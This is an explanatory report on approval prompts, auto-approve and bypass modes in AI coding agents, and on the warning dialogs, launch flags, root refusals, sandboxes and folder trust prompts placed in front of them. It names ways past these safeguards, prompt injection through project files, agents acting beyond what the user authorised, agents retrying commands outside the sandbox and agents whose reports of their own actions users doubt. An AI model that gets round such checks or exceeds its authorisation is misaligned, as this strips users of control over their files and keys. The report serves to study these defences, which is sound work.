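# Opt-in friction: the hurdles before auto-approve in AI agent tools

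## Approval prompts, auto-approve modes and opt-in friction

An AI agent tool is a program that lets an AI model carry out a task on a computer instead of only describing how to do it. The user types a request, and the model works through it by calling tools such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a file editor and sometimes a web browser. Well-known agent tools for programmers include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot, which also runs inside Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. Agent tools can stop before an action and show an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse the action. Auto-approve is any setting that lets actions run without an approval prompt.

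Vendors often make the riskier auto-approve settings harder to turn on than ordinary settings. They show warnings first, require launch options, block the settings on some machines or let employers disable them. Opt-in friction is the effort, time, skill or authority a user needs to turn on such a setting.

### One task, three modes

According to Anthropic, Claude Code can work on files in the folder where it is started and run any command the user could run from the terminal. These commands can install software, delete files and contact remote servers. The model chooses each action after receiving the result of the last one, so the user can't review a full list of actions beforehand.

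In an example from Anthropic, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a code file. The agent runs `npm test`, the usual command for testing a JavaScript project, and three tests fail. It reads auth.ts and the matching test file, edits auth.ts, and runs `npm test` again. All three tests pass. The task takes five tool calls: two reads, one edit and two shell commands.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user must approve edits and most shell commands, but not file reads inside the project. The prompt for the first command is a small box headed "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell). In Anthropic's illustration, the box shows the description "Run the test suite", the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test` commands; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. A user who answers with a plain yes each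 time gets three prompts during this task. Choosing "don't ask again" reduces that to two and saves a rule that also covers later sessions in the same repository (the project folder and its tracked history).

The user approves the text of a command, which can be a poor guide to its effects. `npm test`, for example, runs whatever script the project's own files define under that name. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe the same problem with build commands: a malicious dependency's build script can read the user's private login key while the prompt shows an ordinary-looking build command. A careful user can tell from the prompt whether a command suits the task, but may have to open several files to find out what it will do.

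In model-reviewed mode, a second AI model decides whether to allow risky actions. Claude Code's version is auto mode, now its usual starting mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions are checked. The reads and the edit to auth.ts go ahead without review, since the user can look over edits afterwards in the project's history. Shell commands go to the second model, called the classifier, unless a narrow rule the user saved earlier allows them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read, so the agent's reasoning or text planted in a file is less likely to sway its decision. A fast pass gives a yes or no, and a slower pass re-examines whatever the fast one flagged.

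If a user asked Claude Code to fix tests and it tried to run `npm test`, the classifier would almost certainly allow the command without a prompt. If the classifier blocked an action, the agent would get the reason and try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

The classifier makes mistakes. When Anthropic first described the design, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The sample was small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably a step back for people who had been reading every prompt carefully.

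Other vendors divide the work differently. OpenAI separates what Codex can technically do from when it must stop for approval. A sandbox enforces the technical limits by restricting which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. In Codex's Auto-review mode, a separate agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox, so a test fix that stays within the project would usually not need its review. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three levels for Copilot sessions in VS Code: Manual, Assisted and Allow all. At the Assisted level, a model assesses each tool call, and the user gets a prompt for any call the model does not approve.

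Allow all is a bypass mode, in which almost every action runs without review by a person or a model. Claude Code users turn on bypass mode with a flag (an option typed after the program's name) called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The flag in Copilot's command-line version is `--yolo`. In bypass mode, all five calls in the example run as soon as the model issues them, and the user can only check them afterwards. Claude Code still stops in a few cases, such as to prompt the user before running a command it recognises as deleting their home folder.

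When nothing goes wrong, all three modes end with three passing tests. They differ when the agent tries to clear out a folder as part of the task, or when a file it reads contains a prompt injection, which is text planted to redirect the agent. In manual mode the user can then refuse the action, in model-reviewed mode the classifier may block it, and in bypass mode it goes ahead.

### Why users want fewer prompts

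A small bug fix may set off only three approval prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that a larger job, such as reorganising a program's login code, can set off dozens. The paper found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems it examined. In interviews with 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one complained that prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A prompt also stops the work if the user is away, so anyone who wants an agent to run for hours unattended needs some form of auto-approve.

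Approval prompts also become boring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve nearly every prompt. A person who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, so each new prompt feels like an interruption with no benefit.

The ways to reduce approval prompts are fairly crude. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that they tended towards one of two extremes: frequent prompts that gave users a lot of control, or an opaque AI reviewer that users could hardly adjust.

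### Two kinds of friction

Approval prompts are easy to confuse with the hurdles before auto-approve because both are friction. Prompt friction is the effort of staying in manual mode, which recurs with every action that needs approval, while opt-in friction is the effort of leaving that mode. More prompts encourage people to switch to auto-approve, and higher hurdles encourage them to put up with the prompts.

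Suppose, for illustration, that a user meets forty approval prompts a day and spends five seconds on each, a little over three minutes in total. If auto-approve removes those prompts, a one-time warning dialog that takes thirty seconds to read saves as much time as it took after six skipped prompts. An isolated environment that takes two hours to set up would need 36 working days to do the same. This comparison leaves out the risk, which is the reason for the hurdle, and the irritation of the prompts, which probably matters more than the time they take.

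Sometimes there is almost no hurdle. One of the four answers in Claude Code's prompt switches the session to auto mode, so the user can opt in with the same keypress that approves the command. Saved approvals are a partial opt-in, and they can be broader than they look. GitHub warns that a user who approves the deletion of one named file, and extends that approval to the rest of the session, has allowed Copilot to run any deletion command during that time.

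### What the hurdles cost, and how often

A hurdle can require a click, some reading, some time, technical setup or someone else's permission. The user may have to clear it only once, once per project or once per session.

Claude Code shows a warning dialog the first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, and VS Code shows one the first time someone selects Allow all. Reading the warning is voluntary, and a user who skips it can click once and enter the same mode as someone who reads it. Most of the time spent opting in goes to finding the right option and restarting, because Anthropic does not let a user enter bypass mode from a session that started without it enabled.

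Users may need to change their technical setup when a tool does not allow auto-approve in their current environment. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode under the root account, which has unrestricted rights over the machine, unless it detects that it is inside a sandbox. Users need someone else's permission when their organisation has disabled the mode. However skilled or patient an employee is, they still need an administrator to change the setting.

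Copilot's command-line version shows a folder trust prompt at startup, where the user confirms whether they trust the files in the current folder. This prompt fits slightly awkwardly with the other hurdles because it applies to the tool as a whole and appears even for people who never use auto-approve. It belongs with them because trusting the folder expands what the agent may do with its contents.

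| Family of hurdle | Example | Main cost to the user | How often the user pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogs and flags | Warning before Claude Code's bypass mode; `--yolo` in Copilot | A click, plus reading for those who read; finding the flag | Dialog once; flag every session, unless a saved setting replaces it |
| Environment refusals | Claude Code's refusal to run bypass mode as root | Technical setup | Usually once per machine or container |
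| Folder trust | Copilot's question about the launch folder | A click, plus reading for those who read | Once per project or every session, as the user chooses |
| Administrator controls | Allow all greyed out in VS Code by company policy | Someone else's permission | Usually once, if the administrator agrees at all |

The entries in the last column can change, since users can often turn a repeated step into a one-time one. A Claude Code user can set bypass mode in a personal settings file instead of typing the flag each time. Copilot offers to remember a trusted folder for future sessions. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a similar saved list for Gemini CLI, along with a flag that skips the trust check for one session.

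### Uptake and selection

Judging any of these hurdles requires knowing how much it changes uptake, the share of users or sessions with auto-approve turned on. The share of users can be quite different from the share of sessions, because someone who tried bypass mode once and someone who uses it constantly both count as one user. It also requires knowing the hurdle's selection effect, which is how the people who pass it differ from those who stop at it.

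Two hurdles can turn away the same number of people but differ in how well they screen out those who don't understand the risks. Suppose 40 people want bypass mode and 20 of them understand the risks. A tedious hurdle turns away 20 people more or less at random, leaving about 10 who understand and 10 who don't. A better-designed hurdle also turns away 20, but 18 of the 20 who get through understand. Uptake is the same in both cases, so a usage chart would not show the difference.

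Hurdles can also affect the people who pass them. A warning might teach its reader something, and a requirement to work inside a container (a sealed-off environment with its own files) protects people who comply even if they don't understand the reason for it. In the data, either effect could be mistaken for selection.

### Informed users and persistent users

Whether a user understands the risk is hard to measure, so it helps to have a definition an observer could check. An informed user knows what the mode permits, has limited what the agent can reach, and can recover from damage.

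Knowledge is the condition that users most easily overestimate in themselves. In the survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 73.0% of 115 practitioners believed they fully understood what their agents were doing, yet 62.6% doubted whether agents were really taking the actions they reported. A better test than self-assessment is whether users can correctly predict what the agent would do in the mode they have turned on, such as whether it would delete or upload a file outside the project without an approval prompt.

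An agent's reach is easier to observe. A observer can check whether the agent runs inside a container or sandbox and whether it has access to the user's passwords and keys. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose scope they could establish, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. People mostly report things that went wrong, so this figure can't show how often agents cause harm. It does suggest that when they do, the project folder often fails to contain it.

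Recovery means restoring backups, or work saved in version control, from before the agent started. The damage was irreversible in 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether it was reversible. Anthropic's Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit to auth.ts. Those snapshots do not cover databases, live deployments or other remote systems. A backup also does not help with a leaked password, which the user can only replace.

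Other users, by contrast, get past the hurdle through persistence alone, without meeting these conditions. They click through the dialog without reading it, find the flag on a forum, or copy a colleague's settings file with the acceptance already recorded in it. Informed users have to persist too, since they face the same hurdles. Users who rely on persistence alone may be highly skilled, but someone who knows how to get around a root check doesn't necessarily have a backup. Their persistence also doesn't show a settled preference for running without checks. Salerno and colleagues caution tool makers against treating repeated approvals as evidence of such a preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to someone who turns on bypass mode at the end of a long day of prompts.

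## Product documentation: warning dialogs and launch flags

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all show a written warning on at least one route into bypass mode. Their manuals describe where the warning appears and how users get past it. The manuals don't report how many people stop at the warning, so they are evidence only of how the products are designed.

### Turning on bypass mode in Claude Code

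A developer who gets tired of approval prompts halfway through a Claude Code session can't use Shift+Tab, the shortcut that switches modes, to enter bypass mode unless they made it available at launch. Otherwise, they have to close the session and start again with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or the equivalent `--permission-mode bypassPermissions`. The restart is quick, but it separates the decision to use bypass mode from the prompt that provoked it.

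A third flag, `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, removes that gap. It adds bypass mode to the Shift+Tab cycle without turning it on, so someone who always launches with the flag can switch to bypass mode mid-task.

The first time a user starts an interactive session with the mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. If they accept, they can start work at once. If they decline, Claude Code exits instead of falling back to Manual mode, so they have to launch it again to use it.

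When a user accepts the bypass mode warning, Claude Code adds the line `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt: true` to their personal settings file. Later sessions in every project skip the dialog until someone deletes the line or sets it to false. The user or their organisation can also add the line directly, and Anthropic tells users to do so to fix one error in background sessions. Some people in bypass mode may therefore never have seen the warning.

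Claude Code lets users save bypass mode as the default in the same personal file, but ignores that setting in a project's own settings files and starts in Manual mode instead. Otherwise, a project's author could turn on bypass mode for anyone who downloaded the project.

The `--allow` flag makes bypass mode available, which weakens plan mode even before the user switches to bypass mode. In plan mode, Claude Code normally blocks edits to the project's code until the user approves a plan. In an interactive terminal session with bypass mode available, it stops enforcing that block. The model is still instructed not to edit, but if it tries, the edit goes through without a prompt.

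### Scripts and background sessions

Claude Code shows no dialog in a headless run, which a script starts with nobody present to answer. A script can therefore pass the bypass flag without the warning appearing.

Claude Code has stricter rules for background sessions, which run while the user does something else. If the user has no recorded acceptance, it refuses to start one in bypass mode, and the user must first accept the dialog in an interactive session. A copy of that acceptance in a project's local settings file lets an interactive session skip the dialog, but a background session ignores the copy and starts in Manual mode.

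The difference looks odd because neither kind of run has a person watching. A plausible reason is that headless runs often happen on build servers, where nobody would open an interactive session to click "accept". Either way, the dialog can only affect people who use Claude Code interactively at some point.

From version 2.1.302, a headless run with no mode set starts in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged for approval in advance. The job then fails where an interactive session would show a prompt. Anthropic suggests approving particular commands by rule or starting the run in auto mode. Auto mode and bypass mode each take one flag, so choosing bypass saves no typing.

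### A second opt-in for dangerous deletions

In bypass mode, Claude Code still asks before running `rm` or `rmdir`, the usual deletion commands on Linux and macOS, on what it calls critical paths. These include the root of the disk, the user's home folder and the folder the agent is working in. In the terminal, the prompt has a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and the agent carries on with other work, so an overnight job doesn't stall. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

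Since version 2.1.311, users have been able to remove this prompt too, by setting an environment variable (a named value that a program reads when it starts) called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. There is no dialog, so the warning comes mostly from the variable's name, although Claude Code also prints a line at startup showing whether the variable is working.

The variable is harder to leave on by accident than the bypass setting. Claude Code reads it only from the environment that launches the program, not from settings files. It has no effect in background sessions, the desktop app, the VS Code chat panel or a session that another Claude Code session started. A user can still make it permanent by adding it to their shell configuration file.

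Users who turn off the deletion prompt know that it exists, but they may not understand what they are doing. Claude Code also shows the prompt when it can't fully parse a command, even if the command contains no deletion, and a few false alarms could irritate a user enough to look for a way to turn it off. Keeping the prompt gives limited protection, because the check can miss some deletions and doesn't cover other commands that could remove the same folders.

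### Auto mode needs no opt-in

Users have to opt out of auto mode rather than opt in. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan. Before that, they did so only on individual and team plans. The first session to start this way shows a notice with a link to the manual, but the user doesn't have to accept anything. Someone who wants to approve commands personally must press Shift+Tab or save Manual mode as the default.

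Anthropic makes some exceptions. Organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. Users who had already saved another starting mode keep it, though on individual and team plans Claude Code asks them once whether to change to auto.

A user who has gone back to Manual mode can return to auto mode without a confirmation. Claude Code offers the switch through the shortcut, in approval prompts, and when the user approves a plan. It omits the option from approval prompts that the user's own rules require, because those prompts would still appear in auto mode.

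Auto mode tightens control for users who have saved very broad approvals, such as a rule that allows every shell command. Claude Code suspends these approvals when a session enters auto mode and restores them afterwards. By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from starting another agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window. Without these blocks, an agent might opt in to bypass mode on the user's behalf.

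A simple count of auto-approve users is hard to interpret because it would include everyone who installed Claude Code and never touched the setting. Users have to pass a hurdle to leave auto mode, so an observer can learn more from their choice than from that of the users who stayed.

### VS Code

In VS Code, Copilot users can choose Assisted, which uses a model to review risk, or Allow all, which bypasses review, from a permissions menu in the chat box. Each shows a warning dialog the first time it is selected. The Assisted dialog asks the user to confirm, and Microsoft cautions that the model's risk assessment can make mistakes. Unlike Claude Code, VS Code lets users change level at any point in a session.

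Autopilot has the same kind of dialog as Allow all but automates more. It approves every tool call, retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work. A user who turns it on only to get fewer approval prompts also gives up the chance to answer the agent's questions about the task.

These choices apply to one chat session, although users can change the default level for new sessions. A separate setting, `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`, removes confirmation prompts in every workspace. In September 2025, Microsoft added a warning that users must confirm the first time they enable that setting. Microsoft recommends the session-level option for anyone who doesn't need auto-approve everywhere. The chat command `/yolo` also affects only the current session.

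In VS Code's Agents window, sessions that run in a separate worktree (a second working copy of the project) always use Allow all. Selecting a worktree doesn't look like a permission choice, and Microsoft describes no extra warning for it. A worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the user's own, but it doesn't stop a command from reaching the rest of the computer.

VS Code treats the sandbox as a separate choice. If the user has turned it on, it still restricts terminal commands under Allow all and Autopilot.

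### Codex and ChatGPT

In OpenAI's Codex, Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The default mode lets the agent edit project files and run routine commands inside a sandbox without asking, so Codex users gain less by switching to Full access than users of a tool that prompts for each command gain by turning on auto-approve.

OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, describes two steps for using Full access in the ChatGPT desktop app. The user first switches it on in the general settings, which only adds the mode to the permissions menu and leaves existing chats unchanged. The user then has to select it from that menu. Auto-review must also be switched on in the general settings first.

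A warning next to the switch says that ChatGPT will be able to edit any file on the computer and "run commands with network" without the user's approval, and that this significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks or unexpected behaviour.

People who aren't programmers also see this warning. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes these permission levels for general readers who are thinking of using OpenAI's agent on their own computers. The article quotes the phrase about commands "with network" and marks it "sic". The clumsy phrase matters because an agent with network access can send the user's files to someone else, a risk that a programmer would probably recognize but other readers might not.

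In Codex's command-line version, the user types `/permissions` and selects Full access. OpenAI added a confirmation screen to this process in October 2025, in a code change titled *Add confirmation prompt for enabling full access approvals* (Dylan, 2025). Codex saves the user's acceptance only if the user picks the screen's option to remember it, whereas Claude Code saves it automatically. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex now stores the acceptance in a setting called `notice.hide_full_access_warning`, which is grouped with the settings that record whether a user has dismissed notices about new models.

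Users can also skip the menu by launching Codex with `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* labels this "not recommended" but describes no dialog for it. The flag therefore appears to bypass the warning, whereas Claude Code shows new users its warning when they use its launch flag. Scripts can use the Codex flag too, though OpenAI's *Command line options* advises using it only inside an isolated runner. Users can also make Full access the default with two settings, one for the sandbox and one for approvals, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

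Codex's `--yolo` flag removes the sandbox and the approval prompts, and it also makes Codex fetch live web pages by default instead of searching a stored index. OpenAI says the stored index reduces exposure to prompt injection, so users who opt in this way are more exposed to that attack and have fewer protections against it.

OpenAI has also retired a friendlier-sounding flag, `--full-auto`, which let scripts run without approval inside the sandbox. The company first kept the flag working with a deprecation warning, but Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that scripts using it now fail. Vaughan gives a replacement that states the sandbox level and the approval policy separately. This longer version makes the choice easier to see for anyone who reads the script, but someone who pastes it in to get a broken job running again won't learn much from it.

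### The routes compared

The table counts each launch option, selection or confirmation as one step.

| Route | Steps the first time | Does acceptance persist? | Scope of the mode | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Two: launch option, dialog | Yes, automatically | One session, or every session if saved as the default | Headless runs skip the dialog; background sessions need a recorded acceptance |
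| Claude Code, no deletion prompt | One more: environment variable | No dialog to accept | Sessions launched with the variable set | No dialog to skip |
| Claude Code, auto mode | None | Nothing to accept; one notice | Interactive sessions by default | Headless runs start in Manual mode unless told otherwise |
| VS Code, Assisted, Allow all or Autopilot | Two: selection, dialog | Yes; the dialog is for first use | One chat session, unless the user changes the default | None described |
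| VS Code, global setting | Two: setting, dialog | Yes; the dialog is for first use | Every workspace | None described |
| ChatGPT desktop app, Full access | Two: settings switch, menu | Yes; the mode stays in the menu | Selected from the menu; existing chats don't change | None described |
| Codex command line, Full access menu | Two: selection, confirmation | Only if the user chooses "remember" | Current session | Scripts can use the flag instead |
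| Codex command line, `--yolo` | One: launch flag | No dialog described | One run | Scripts can pass the same flag |

Most routes to auto-approve take two steps the first time, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how strict a tool is. Scope varies much more. In VS Code, one click on a confirmation button can apply to a single chat or to every workspace on the machine, depending on which setting opened the dialog.

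The vendors also differ in how model review is turned on. Microsoft asks users to confirm it, OpenAI's desktop app makes them enable it in settings, and Anthropic turns it on for them. Even if the same people used all three tools, their uptake of model-reviewed modes would probably differ a lot for this reason alone.

### What the warnings tell users

OpenAI's Full access text is the most concrete because it names what the agent can do and what might go wrong. Microsoft says to use Allow all and Autopilot only "when you trust the workspace and understand the security implications". This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what the implications are. Anthropic tells users to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access, where the agent can't damage the main system.

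No vendor describes a dialog that tests users' understanding by asking them to predict what the agent would do. The saved record shows only that someone accepted the warning, not whether they read it.

OpenAI's *Elevated risk labels* asks users to turn on the marked features only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them. This is a weak check because users assess themselves. OpenAI also offers these features outside its standard representations and warranties, and Anthropic asks users to accept responsibility. Together, these terms suggest that warnings serve partly to settle who bears the loss, which a dialog can do even if the user learns nothing from it.

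Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the manual for the data company's CoCo agent, gives a more informative warning. It states that auto mode "isn't a security boundary" and that scripts running on the user's own machine aren't confined. Users can respond by moving the work into a container.

The warnings give the least guidance on recovery. OpenAI advises Codex users to commit often so that they can roll back in small steps, but this advice is in its security guide, not beside the Full access switch. Anthropic comes closest to covering recovery in its instructions for removing the deletion prompt, where it tells users to do so only in an isolated environment "whose contents you can afford to lose". A user in ordinary bypass mode could lose just as much if the check misses a deletion.

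## Product documentation: root refusals, containers and sandboxes

A user can click through a warning dialog without reading it, but can't click past a tool's check of the environment it is running in. The simplest check concerns the user account. An agent's commands normally run under the account of the person who started it, and that account's rights determine which files those commands can change. A mistaken command run under an ordinary account can delete that person's documents but can't overwrite the operating system. Under root, the administrator account on Linux and macOS, the same mistake can wreck the whole machine, including other people's files.

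Users can also limit the damage by running the agent in a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine separates the agent from the host computer more strongly because it is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of an operating system, while a container shares the host's kernel.

### Claude Code's root refusal

On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to run bypass mode as root unless it is in a sandbox it recognises. The refusal also covers launches through `sudo`, a command that runs a program with root privileges. Anthropic describes no equivalent check for administrator accounts on Windows.

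The refusal can affect people who have already isolated the agent. Docker, a widely used container program, runs software as root unless the container's configuration names another user. A developer who runs Claude Code in a plain Docker container for safety may therefore run into the refusal, while someone who runs it on a laptop under an ordinary account does not.

Anthropic publishes an example development container (one that a code editor can open and work in) that avoids this problem. Claude Code runs in it as a non-root user, and a firewall blocks outgoing connections except to approved addresses. To use it for their own projects, developers install the editor's container extension, copy the configuration, adjust it to their programming tools, build the container and sign in to Claude Code inside it.

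The root check only ensures that Claude Code runs without root privileges. From an ordinary account, it can still delete the user's photographs and projects, or read their login keys and send them to a stranger. For someone working alone on a laptop, those files probably matter more than the operating system, which they can reinstall.

### Isolation as advice

Anthropic advises users to isolate bypass mode, which they can do by running it inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that encloses all of Claude Code. However, Anthropic states that "Claude Code does not require a container" and describes a team's shared development container as a convention. On a laptop with an ordinary account, bypass mode starts once the user accepts the warning dialog.

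OpenAI also appears not to enforce its similar advice about Codex's bypass flag. Its *Agent approvals & security* describes no refusal to run as root and no check for a container. Codex does check at launch whether the project folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands there, and otherwise it recommends read-only access. Users can choose a different setting in either case.

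An early version of Codex had a stricter rule. *fix: only allow running without sandbox if explicitly marked in safe container*, a code change by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, made Codex stop with an error if a command required a sandbox and none was available. Previously, it had carried on without one on Linux and Windows. Outside macOS, users could still proceed by declaring that their environment was already locked down, but Codex did not verify this.

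Using a container still carries some risk. In Anthropic's development container, the agent works directly on the user's project files on the host, so it can damage them. Anthropic warns that a malicious project could steal anything accessible inside the container, including the user's Claude Code credentials. Both companies recommend using these containers only with repositories the user trusts.

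### Auto-approve with a sandbox

Built-in sandboxes take less work than containers because the tool supplies the boundary. Codex users can keep that boundary while turning off approval prompts, since the two have separate settings. The sandbox has three levels:

- `read-only` lets the agent inspect files.
- `workspace-write` also lets it edit the project and run routine commands, with network access off by default.
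- `danger-full-access` removes the limits on files and network access.

The approval policy `never` works with every sandbox mode. Suppose a user wants Codex to fix some tests overnight. With `workspace-write` and `never`, it can edit the code and run `npm test` without prompting. If the tests try to download a package, the sandbox blocks the connection and Codex has to continue without the package. With `danger-full-access`, the download can go ahead, but a command could also delete the user's home folder. Someone who uses `--yolo` only to stop the prompts also loses the sandbox, which they may not have meant to give up.

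VS Code's optional sandbox stays active under Allow all and covers terminal commands, but not every tool the agent can use. Turning it on can reduce prompts in Manual mode, because Copilot can approve sandboxed commands automatically, even when the user's rules require a prompt. Microsoft still labels the sandbox a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is optional and covers shell commands. If the user turns it on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting makes the program exit. By default, the agent can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry needs no approval. Users can prevent these retries by turning on strict sandbox mode. Even then, the sandbox doesn't cover the agent's file editor or connections to outside tools, so Anthropic considers it insufficient for fully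 unattended work.

Google's Gemini CLI appears to turn on a sandbox when the user launches it with `--yolo`, which turns on auto-approve. According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, the sandbox is otherwise off by default. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* doesn't include `--yolo` among the ways to turn it on, and CodeNote's developer guide, *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously*, gives separate commands for auto-approve with and without the sandbox. Users would be wise to check that the sandbox is running. On macOS, the built-in sandbox's default profile allows network access and broad file reads, so an agent redirected by a prompt injection might still be able to read a private file and send it elsewhere.

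Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to its individual, Pro and Ultra accounts on June 18, 2026, and Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs those users to its Antigravity tools. Antigravity's command-line version has a mode called `proceed-in-sandbox`. According to a changelog distributed by Fedora Copr, a software-packaging service, it automatically approves terminal commands that run inside the sandbox and prompts the user when a command tries to bypass it. Users have to choose this mode. The settings screen in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows the sandbox off and approval requests on.

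| Tool and mode | Documented environment check | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Refuses root on Linux and macOS, except in a recognised sandbox | Optional |
| Codex, `never` with `workspace-write` | None | On |
| Codex, Full access | None | Off |
| VS Code, Allow all | None | Optional; stays on if enabled |
| Gemini CLI, `--yolo` | None | On by default, according to the configuration reference |
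| Antigravity CLI, `proceed-in-sandbox` | Prompts if a command tries to bypass the sandbox | Required for auto-approved commands |

### Hurdles that reduce harm themselves

Requiring a container can reduce harm even if the requirement screens out nobody. A user who moves the agent into a container only because the tool requires it gets the same protection as an expert who chose the same container, whereas a warning does not protect someone who clicks through it without reading it.

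*Sandboxing*, a guide from the code editor maker Zed, explains that in a sandbox the operating system blocks access to restricted resources even if the agent ignores its instructions. In Claude Code's sandbox, the limits also cover any programs that a command starts, according to the University of Vermont's user guide. This is an advantage over approving commands by their text.

How much harm a sandbox prevents depends on where its boundary lies. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. Without network limits, the agent could upload the user's login keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. A boundary around the project folder could help prevent the kind of harm outside the folder that Zhong and colleagues documented, but it would do much less to protect the project itself, because the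 agent needs permission to edit it.

By this standard, the root refusal is a weak hurdle. The easiest way to satisfy it is to switch to an ordinary account, which protects the operating system but leaves the user's own files exposed. Requiring a properly configured sandbox would protect more.

The main objection to isolation is that it takes time to set up and can block legitimate work, which encourages people to skip it. Warski, a developer who wanted Claude Code to work autonomously, ruled out running bypass mode directly on the host but found that setting up a suitable container "proved not so trivial". Anthropic's sandbox runtime also needs some preparation. It blocks network access by default, so users must list the addresses Claude Code needs. They must also list the folders it may change.

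Some people give up on a sandbox after trying it. DeepakNess, a blogger, turned off Antigravity's terminal sandbox because of repeated requests to run a command that would change a folder's ownership. In a forum post, *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, another Antigravity user complained that the sandbox blocked tools the project needed and described ways around the restriction. A few complaints can't show how common this is, especially since people have little reason to post about a sandbox that works, but they illustrate how a strict requirement could backfire if frustrated users end up with neither approval prompts nor a sandbox.

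Built-in sandboxes partly answer this objection because they need less setup. Codex's sandbox is on by default and needs no extra installation on macOS. On Linux, OpenAI tells users to install one package first, and Ubuntu 24.04 may need an extra security profile. If the profile doesn't work, OpenAI's fallback is to disable one of Ubuntu's own restrictions across the whole machine.

Other products put the isolation in place before the user chooses a mode, so users don't have to build it. Docker offers a ready-made sandbox that starts Claude Code in bypass mode by default. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and Claude Code's cloud sessions run by default in virtual machines that Anthropic manages.

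Sandboxes can also reduce interruptions, which is what users wanted from bypass mode. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84% in internal use, according to Inventive HQ, a technology company. Having fewer prompts gives people a reason to keep the sandbox on, but the figure doesn't show how many did, and Anthropic's staff may not be typical users.

Blocked work is harder to avoid. Gemini CLI can ask the user to grant a sandboxed command extra access for a single run, and Codex users can add folders to the sandbox or allow particular commands outside it. These exceptions let people keep the sandbox, but each one requires another prompt or some configuration.

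OpenAI does much of this configuration for its own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company adds developers' usual folders to the sandbox, allows common harmless commands outside it and approves some web addresses in advance. Auto-review handles requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, and an administrator rule prevents staff from choosing Full access. Developers working alone have to make these adjustments themselves, and can turn the sandbox off if the setup becomes too much trouble.

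## Product documentation: folder trust prompts

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, but a project's settings can change how the agent behaves before it runs any commands. Agent tools often read these settings from the folder they start in so that a team can share one configuration. Someone who downloads a stranger's project also gets the stranger's settings.

That configuration can include rules that approve commands in advance. It can also include hooks, which are commands the tool runs automatically at set points, such as before each tool call, and it can define Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools.

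Suppose a downloaded project's settings allow the agent to run `npm test` without the user's approval. Since the project also defines what `npm test` does, its author has written both the command and the approval for it. Vendors address this problem with folder trust prompts. The tool holds back some of the folder's configuration until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

### From many warnings to one question

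Microsoft added this question to VS Code in 2021, well before the editor had agents. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) describes several ways an editor could end up running a project's code, such as a build task that starts before debugging or a malicious linter (a program that checks code for mistakes) inside the project. The VS Code team had been adding a separate warning for each. Users got several slightly different prompts, none of which covered the whole project, and the team kept having to write more.

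Workspace Trust replaced these warnings with a single question about whether the user trusts the folder's authors. If the user says no, VS Code opens the folder in Restricted Mode, where they can read and edit files but can't use features that might run the project's code.

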